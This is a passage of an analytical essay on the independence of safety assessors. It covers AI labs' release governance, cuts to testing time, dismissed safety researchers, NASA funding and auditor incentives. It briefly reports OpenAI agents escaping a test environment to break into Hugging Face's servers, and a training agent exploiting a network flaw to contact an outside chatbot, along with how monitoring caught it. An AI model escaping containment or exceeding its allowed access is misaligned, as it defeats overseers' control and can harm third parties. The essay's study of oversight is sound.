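Boeing's confidential survey of its assessors recorded widespread concern two years before the first crash. A survey can't establish how much improper pressure there was, and people who fear retaliation may not answer honestly even when promised anonymity. But 29% of those who replied said they worried about the consequences of reporting pressure, which was reason enough to investigate.

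## Safety and evaluation staff inside AI companies

A company's own staff do most of the testing before it releases a frontier AI model. They can see training data, unfinished versions and monitoring records that outsiders rarely get. They are also paid by a company that wants to release the model, preferably before its rivals release theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have written rules about who reviews the results and who approves a release. The rules differ mainly in how the people who make those decisions are overseen.

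### Who tests, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The company disclosed this in August 2026 while denying a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In both, senior staff now have separate responsibility for each type of risk, but the accounts differ on whether the team still exists. If it doesn't, it may be unclear who below Jain is responsible for a danger that falls between two areas.

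OpenAI's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments, which recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. An appendix to the April 2025 version gives the chief executive, or someone he designates, the final say on a release, though the board can reverse a decision.

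The Safety and Security Committee is a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the risks, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law.

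OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group can examine the decisions at each stage but apparently doesn't have to. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an account of a safety incident, and if people disagree, the group decides.

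Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the evidence and any staff feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar.

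Anthropic set up the Trust, a group of outsiders without shares in the company, to elect a majority of the company's directors. In April 2026, it gave the Trust three further powers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which weigh the dangers of its models against their benefits. It must approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects, and it receives regular briefings. These powers help the Trust learn about problems but don't let it block a release.

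At Google DeepMind, an internal committee, the Responsibility and Safety Council, made the release decisions for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's 2025 documents for the models. People outside the development team ran the tests that informed those decisions. They told the developers their general findings but kept the test questions secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. This secrecy gives the testers some technical independence in addition to their separation from the development team. Google has said much less about who appoints the council's members, or when the board of its parent company, Alphabet, would hear of a disagreement.

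### How much managerial independence the staff have

None of these arrangements meets the National Academies committee's definition of managerial independence, because the testers all work for the developer. The American nuclear rule is a fairer standard. It requires only that testers report to someone with enough independence from cost and schedule.

OpenAI's chief executive doesn't obviously meet even that standard, because he answers for the company's revenue and competitive progress as well as its safety. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. His expertise suits him to the job, but the arrangement has a similar weakness because he also helped lead the research whose results he had to judge. A committee such as Google DeepMind's spreads the decision among several people, but they all still work for the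 developer.

The boards therefore matter, but outsiders know little about how they use their powers. Zico Kolter, who chaired OpenAI's committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board did not cite a dispute over a particular model, but the episode showed that directors can be unable to use a power they formally hold.

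A board also needs to know what the testers found. Anthropic's 2025 rule met this need fairly well because it gave the directors and the Trust the evidence itself and staff comments, though only after the executives had decided. OpenAI's committee can ask leadership for reports. It is not public whether the committee routinely sees the testers' own words or a summary by the people who approved the release, how often leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or who sets the testers' pay and appraisals.

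According to its governance framework, OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it could not rule that out. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below that level. The company went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, meaning full arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

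The evidence often needs interpretation, though. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The experiments with auditors and forensic experts suggest that an employer's interests are most likely to influence subjective judgements like these.

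The companies also write the rules that their staff apply. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. He asks Congress to replace this system with mandatory requirements.

Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit Anthropic to the latter unless others follow. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set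 the pace. A revision in April clarified that the company can still pause whenever it chooses.

Anthropic's argument may be correct, but the change makes competitors' behaviour a formal factor in a safety decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A tester who objects to a release under such rules may have to argue about what competitors are doing as well as about the model itself. Both companies publish changes to their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see when a requirement has become weaker.

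### Shorter testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. She had spoken to eight people familiar with the process. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a later and more capable model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

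OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Critics also complained that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were essentially the same.

Both accounts could be true. A program can run thousands of questions overnight that would have taken a team weeks, so a shorter evaluation need not include fewer tests. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and a hurried evaluator may stop before discovering what a model can do. The critics were mostly anonymous, and OpenAI was defending its own record. Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter, such as a list of the problems testers found in each week of a longer evaluation.

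OpenAI has since added several checks. Its governance framework treats the result of a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Lehane describes a compulsory alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model in 2026. It tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and takes place before staff can use the model more widely. Some checking therefore happens earlier, when the release date should have less influence.

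The framework still relies first on "scalable evaluations" that measure rough indicators of danger, and it lists slower work by human experts and outside groups as additional evidence. It sets no minimum time for testing. A fixed minimum of, say, six months would be too long for a small update, and a company could wait it out without doing much testing. Instead, the testers could decide when they have finished, and any manager who wanted to stop them earlier would have to record the reason.

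Anthropic had a milder problem with deadlines in 2024. It reported finishing one round of evaluations three days after its policy's three-month limit, and said the delay had improved their quality. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company itself judged that each lapse had posed minimal risk. Publishing the lapses was to its credit, but an outside assessor might have judged them differently.

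### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

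Korbak's account centres on METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. He said he received no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

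OpenAI denied this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what the researchers had shared.

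Without that detail, an outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to disclose them. It may also be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty, and the case involved contact with an organisation that was investigating OpenAI. It therefore could not easily show anyone else that its decision was fair, even if it was.

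Outside evaluators need employees to explain how a system works and where it is weak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, they give employees who are unsure what they may say good reason to say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. No published survey shows whether that happened, and the three have an interest in saying that it did.

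OpenAI could reduce the damage and still protect its secrets by stating in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting someone outside the chain of command, such as the board committee, review any dismissal that arises from such contact. The three researchers also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

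### Pauses and a withheld release

OpenAI also stopped work on safety grounds several times in the same months, which must have been expensive. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest model it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also held back its largest planned training run while it tightened its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the highest danger level for hacking in the company's framework.

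In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company also paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after an agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The wider pause lasted until 1 October, while OpenAI investigated and added two separate barriers.

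Anthropic made a similar early decision. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released a version to the public in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

These decisions count against the view that safety staff in AI companies are only for show. OpenAI gave up days or weeks of training while racing its competitors, and somebody had to tell its leaders that the withheld model wasn't good enough. The decisions are weaker evidence of managerial independence. News coverage attributed them to OpenAI and not to a named committee, and the company's framework leaves the final decision to its leadership. It isn't known whether leaders acted on a recommendation they would rather have rejected. Two of the pauses also followed escapes by the company's own models, when the case for stopping was unusually strong. A harder test would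 be whether leaders delayed a fixed release date because a tester had a worrying but ambiguous result about a model that had done no visible damage.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a way to give the board its own source of information. He adapts a model that banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell a product form the first line and manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk, security and compliance form the second line, advising the first and challenging its decisions. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of management.

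OpenAI's safety teams and its Safety Advisory Group resemble a second line. They help decide which tests a model needs and which safeguards are adequate, so they can't independently judge whether those tests and safeguards work. An internal auditor could review a past release without repeating the tests. She could check how many days the testers had, whether they examined the final version, and which of their warnings reached the board and in what words. If the testers had asked for two more weeks and a product manager had refused, the board would hear about it from an auditor whom that manager couldn't dismiss.

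In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that this might not be enough, but thinks AI companies should at least adopt what is already good practice elsewhere. Alphabet, like other large listed companies, has internal auditors, but it is not public whether they examine how Google DeepMind tests its models.

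Banks used this model before the 2008 financial crisis, which is a reason not to expect too much of it. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, found that second-line staff often lacked independence and expertise, and that internal auditors' risk assessments could be inadequate. AI companies would face the same shortage of expertise. Few auditors can tell whether an evaluator has tried hard enough to bring out an AI model's abilities, and those who can might prefer to build or test models themselves.

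In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues raise a different objection, that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. They argue for rigorous third-party audits. A company employs its internal auditors, and their reports normally go only to its directors, so a customer or regulator has to trust the company's account of what they found.

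That objection is sound, but it doesn't defeat Schuett's proposal, which is mainly about informing the board. An internal auditor can be present all year and see material that a company would hesitate to show an outsider. The auditor can also keep records that make an outside audit quicker and harder to mislead. The proposal fails if the directors don't want to hear bad news, because then the third line reports to people who won't act on its findings.

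### Legal protection for staff who report risks

An employee whose concerns the company won't listen to may go to the authorities. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave limited help to AI safety staff because most such laws protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, and few regulations covered the dangers of frontier models. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. Weeks earlier, Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

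California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns, or from using a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

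If the employee sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to whoever made a report, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. The last requirement gives safety staff a legal route to the board that doesn't depend on their manager. Anthropic expanded its own internal channels in early 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach its policy.

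The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out contractors, and probably a programmer in another department who notices a problem. Other California law protects employees more generally if they report a violation of the law, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

The act also lists who may receive a protected report: the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. An evaluator such as METR is not on the list, so an employee who told METR about a danger might have no protection under the act. Korbak's defence was instead that talking to METR was ordinary work, not whistleblowing.

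SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can also report her company for breaking its own commitments. This helps more when the commitments are firm. If a framework guaranteed testers 30 days with the final model, a tester who got only five could report a clear violation. OpenAI's framework contains no such guarantee, so a tester there would have to show that the shorter testing period created a specific and substantial danger, and she may have needed more time with the model to find that danger.

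## Financial independence: who pays and who can cut the money

Financial independence keeps the people who want a release from deciding how much checking it gets. Without it, a tester who is free to report a danger may lack the money to find it. The pump tester needed two weeks to investigate the repeated dose properly, but the release budget covered two days.

### Control of the budget

Under the National Academies committee's definition, the organisation that controls the money for checking software must be outside both the contractor that writes the software and the office that manages the project. IEEE requires that organisation to be independent of the developer. Both give the same two reasons for these requirements.

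Managers can divert money meant for testing. A late project needs more programmers, and managers can easily pay them from the testing budget because much of it is still unspent near the deadline. The pump's release manager could spend a week of the tester's budget on finishing the display screen without meaning any harm. IEEE warns that this can happen when a developer controls the budget for checking its own work.

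A manager who could cut the budget can influence the assessor without cutting anything. If he sets her funding for next year, she knows that delaying this year's release might reduce it. He doesn't have to mention it, and anyone who later looked for evidence of pressure would probably find none. It therefore makes sense to ask who could cut the money, as well as whether anyone has.

Who controls the money matters more than where it came from. A company can pay for its own assessment without controlling it if it pays a fixed fee in advance to a body that chooses the assessor. A separate budget gives little protection if the developer decides how large it is. The committee's definition would not allow this arrangement, but IEEE's 2004 edition does. It treats a checking team as financially independent when the main contractor, which also manages the development, sets aside a separate budget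 for it. The separate budget makes it harder to divert money unnoticed, but the contractor can set aside less next time.

### How NASA paid its checkers

The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had independent management, but the Shuttle programme paid for part of its checking. The safety offices at NASA's other centres had similar arrangements in the early 1990s. According to the General Accounting Office's *Space Program Safety* (1990), these offices had budgets totalling about $124 million, more than 90% of which came from the projects they oversaw and the headquarters offices that supervised those projects.

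Staff at NASA's Johnson Space Center told GAO that the Space Station project office had significantly underfunded its safety work and then refused a request for more money. They kept a "minimal" programme going with other funds they had some discretion over. They also couldn't use one project's funds to examine another, even if the second had become more urgent. In July 1989 Johnson's director of safety had warned headquarters that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity", and pointed out that NASA had used the same funding arrangement before the Challenger accident.

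Safety managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center said they had never had a funding problem, and that project managers were responsible for safety and so could reasonably pay for it. NASA's leaders also argued against central funding. They feared that project managers who no longer paid for safety would leave it to the safety office, and that the two groups would have less contact. They also expected to need many more administrators. GAO doubted that so many would be needed, since the centres' safety budgets came to about 1% of NASA's spending on research and development. It wanted NASA's most senior managers to decide between the needs of a project and those of the people overseeing it. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

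A manager who pays for safety may take it more seriously, as NASA said. That is a reason for a project to pay for its own safety engineering, which GAO accepted, but not a reason for the project to set the budget of the people who review that engineering.

GAO found no case in which the funding arrangement had made the safety offices less effective. This finding offers limited reassurance, because a fault that nobody had the money to look for goes unrecorded until it causes an accident. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle programme was deciding for itself how much safety oversight it needed, and that NASA's human spaceflight managers had cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. The Board contrasted this with the Navy's submarine and reactor programmes, which kept both technical and funding authority over safety away from programme managers.

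NASA's specialist software checkers work at a centre in Fairmont, West Virginia, built with a $10 million grant that Congress required in its budget for fiscal 1992. For years NASA charged their work to whichever programme they were checking. According to NASA's *Mapping Our Progress* (2003), this changed after an internal review. From fiscal 2004, the money came from the agency's general budget, and a board drawn from across NASA decided which projects should have priority. By 2014 the checkers' budget was grouped with those of the chief engineer and the headquarters safety office, separate from the budgets for science and exploration (NASA 2014, slide presentation).

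The old arrangement gave a project manager a reason not to ask for a check, since it would cost him money and might bring him bad news. Shortly before the change, NASA's inspector general found in *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) that the agency had never given the Fairmont staff a complete list of its software projects, so they had to contact the centres and search project websites to learn what NASA was building. The audit also describes a $72 million laboratory for the space station that nobody had assessed for independent checking until the auditors raised it. The auditors blamed poor management controls and didn't mention cost, so money may not have been a factor.

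With central funding, however, the checkers could run out of money. According to NASA OIG's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), NASA selected 17 projects for checking in fiscal 2014 but could afford only 13. The other four had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. Some of the shortage was avoidable. In fiscal 2013, about a third of the programme's $37.5 million went on running its offices and administration. NASA spent $3.41 million that year operating a building it didn't own, and $556,128 on two rented floors next door that held about three times as many of the programme's workers.

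Moving the budget away from the projects also doesn't protect it from politicians. Beard's *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility* reported that the White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 would reduce the programme's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. The share supplied by NASA's exploration, space operations and science accounts would have risen from about 9% to about 28%, making the programme more dependent on the parts of NASA that run missions. In January 2026 Congress rejected deep cuts to NASA as a whole, according to Klotz's *NASA Wins Bipartisan Support In Fiscal 2026 Congressional Budget*, but that didn't guarantee the programme's funding.

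### What an honest report costs when the client pays

NASA's projects paid for the checks on their software, but the projects and their checkers were at least part of the same agency. Many industries use an arrangement called "auditee pays", in which the company under assessment chooses its assessor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year.

Suppose the pump company hires an outside laboratory, which makes a profit of 1 million a year from the contract and expects to keep it for five more years. The laboratory discovers the repeated dose. If it reports the fault, there is a 40% chance that the company will take its business elsewhere:

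expected cost of an adverse report = 0.40 × 5 × 1 million = 2 million

If the laboratory passes the pump anyway, there is a 5% chance that someone will expose the false report. Damages and lost clients would then cost it 20 million:

expected cost of a false pass = 0.05 × 20 million = 1 million

The laboratory is better off by 1 million if it lies. Its managers may be honest anyway, but honesty will cost the laboratory money, and a less scrupulous competitor can take the clients it loses. The calculation leaves out harm to any patients who receive a double dose, because the laboratory loses money over that harm only if someone discovers the lie.

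If a regulator assigns the laboratory at random and the pump company can't replace it, the laboratory loses nothing by issuing an adverse report, while a false pass still carries an expected loss of 1 million. The separation doesn't have to be perfect, because an adverse report costs the laboratory less than a false pass as long as the chance of losing the client is below 20%. The company could still offer a bribe, though, and anything over 1 million would cover the laboratory's expected loss.

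Repeat checks raise the expected cost of lying. Suppose another laboratory retests one pump in five and always notices a false pass. The chance of exposure rises from 5% to 24%, and the expected cost of lying rises to 4.8 million, so any bribe would have to be larger too. But much depends on the penalty for failing a repeat check. If the laboratory loses only 5 million because nobody has been hurt yet, the expected cost of a false pass is 1.8 million, and lying is still slightly cheaper than honesty.

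Higher penalties also raise the cost of lying. With the chance of exposure at 5%, the penalty has to exceed 40 million to make lying unprofitable on average, and a penalty of 60 million would make a false pass cost 3 million on average. However, a laboratory worth 30 million can't lose more than that, however large the fine, so its expected cost is at most 1.5 million and it still gains by lying. Large penalties may also drive careful laboratories out of the business if they fear a court will mistake an honest error for a lie.

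All of this assumes that the laboratory knows it is lying. The experiments on unconscious bias suggest that an assessor may favour her client without weighing the consequences, and penalties would do little to correct that bias.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested random assignment and repeat checks on real auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

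The system required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could ban those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave most of them only a cursory review.

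The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half to keep the existing system. For the other half, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
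- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the factories under the old system. The auditors had put only 7% of factories over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers put 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

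That figure fell by about 80% under the new system, to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the fall wasn't only because more honest firms had joined the scheme. Some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of their particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

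About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely moved, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Factories slightly over the limit probably changed little because they had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

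The result for emissions is less certain than the result for reporting. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half. They give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including the factories' past records.

The trial can't show which of the changes made auditors more truthful. Random assignment, the higher fixed fee from a central pool and the repeat checks all began together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some evidence of its effect. The pollution reported by auditors under the new system fell during 2009, then jumped at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. But no group had the first three changes without the bonus in 2010, so something else at that time could have caused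 the jump.

The changes probably depend on each other, as Duflo and colleagues argue. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still not measure anything. Repeat checks would be less effective if factories could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would be less effective if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the scheme would have no reason to expect the same results.

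The whole scheme seemed to be worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may have been too short for auditors and the engineers to start colluding.

Software assessors would be harder to check than pollution auditors. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect similar numbers, but teams testing an infusion pump may disagree about what to test. The second team may also need almost as long as the first to understand the product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they must first learn a client's business, and software assessors would need similarly long assignments.

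### Rules for financial auditors

Accounting firms also depend on fees from the companies they audit. Governments have mostly kept this arrangement and tried to limit the harm. The laboratory example helps explain their main rules.

American law and the international code of ethics for accountants both prohibit audit fees that depend on the result. If the pump company paid the laboratory an extra 500,000 for a pass, an adverse report would cost the laboratory that much more. The ban removes this bonus, but the laboratory still has 2 million in future business at stake.

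Other rules limit the other services an auditor can sell to a client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling listed clients several services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. The European Union generally caps fees for permitted non-audit services at 70% of the average audit fee. If the laboratory also made 2 million a year from advising the pump company, it would risk losing 3 million a year by reporting honestly, and the expected cost of an honest report would rise from 2 million to 6 million.

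The international code also limits dependence on a single client. If a listed company supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and have another accountant review its work. After five years it must normally resign. Enron would not have triggered this rule, because it supplied only about 1% of Andersen's American revenue. But it was much more important to Andersen's Houston office, where the people who ran the audit worked. A firm-wide cap can therefore miss the dependence of the people who sign the report.

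The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also moved the job of hiring and paying a listed company's auditor from its executives to a committee of independent directors. This is closer to financial independence, but the directors still work for the company being audited. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US financial regulator wanted to go further and make companies change auditors regularly. Congress rejected this, though the European Union later adopted a version of it.

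Changing auditors regularly leaves each one with less future income to lose. With one year left on the contract, an honest report would cost the laboratory only 400,000. Yet Gujarat's auditors couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years, and they still filed false reports on a large scale. An auditor about to lose one client wants to attract the next, and a reputation for leniency helps if clients want lenient auditors.

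### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They once sold their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s the largest agencies have mainly charged the borrowers. This change lets researchers compare ratings paid for by investors with ratings paid for by borrowers.

Moody's began to charge companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In a 2012 paper, the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged companies, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A strength of the study is that it covers one agency before and after the change, with a competitor for comparison, although the payment systems were not assigned at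 random.

Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies of credit ratings. In 2011 Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with new business, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that being close to the sale can affect a judgement even when both teams have the same employer.

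The gap widened with the amount of business at stake. Borrowers may give more information to the agencies they pay, and a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, but that would not easily explain the widening. The studies fit the results from Gujarat, where auditors also favoured whoever hired them.

In 2008 New York's attorney general made the rating agencies agree to charge their fees upfront. Before that, a borrower could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the most generous one. An agency paid upfront gets its fee whatever it concludes, much as an auditor does under the ban on results-based fees, but the borrower still decides which agencies to ask next time.

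### Every payer has an interest

Everyone who pays for an assessment wants something from it, but payers differ in what they want and in whether they can punish an assessor for one unwelcome result. Changing who pays can therefore do more than exchange one bias for another.

A customer usually wants to know about faults before buying. A hospital that paid for the pump's assessment would have little reason to conceal a fault that repeats a dose, though it might still want the pump approved quickly if it were short of pumps. Customers also tend to wait for each other to pay, because a hospital can benefit from a report that another hospital bought. Photocopiers may have caused this problem for the rating agencies by letting investors share reports that only one of them had bought.

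Insurers lose money when a product they cover fails, so they have a strong reason to want accurate results. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. But an insurer that learns of a fault may raise the premium instead of insisting on a repair. It also has little stake in harm that its policies exclude, or in losses above the policy limit.

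A publicly funded regulator doesn't need the pump company's business. Its staff may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a dangerous pump they approved but may never hear of a good one they delayed. They can also be too lenient if they come to share the industry's outlook or hope to work in it. The regulator's budget depends on politicians, who may cut it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its assessments, and the companies can lobby for cuts.

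A levy makes the industry pay without letting any company choose how its money is spent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a board to inspect audit firms and funded it with a fee on listed companies based on their size. A company that dislikes an inspector's findings can't withhold the fee. The companies may still lobby together for a smaller levy or a weaker board, but that is slower and more visible than replacing an auditor. Gujarat's central pool worked similarly, except that the researchers raised the money for the trial.

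Donors fund some of the organisations that evaluate AI models. They often have no financial stake in a product, and they can support work that no customer would buy. But many donors give because they hold a view about a technology, and an assessor who relies on such a donor may hesitate to report that a danger the donor feared turned out to be small. A donor can also stop giving at any time.

The pump company's money carries the greatest risk because the company wants a particular result and can reward the laboratory for it immediately. A levy with random assignment most directly weakens the link between result and reward. Where a levy isn't possible, an assessor can get some of the same protection from several payers with different interests, as long as none supplies so much that withdrawing it would shut the assessor down. The assessor also needs the money committed before starting and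 for long enough to finish, since even a well-meaning payer may run short of money halfway through.

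## Degrees of independence and what distance costs

Few projects give their assessor complete technical, managerial and financial independence. The pump company could hire an outside laboratory, borrow a programmer from another department, or ask the developer at the next desk to check the code. A more independent assessor is better protected from development pressure, but tends to be slower, more expensive and less well informed.

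### The five forms in IEEE 1012

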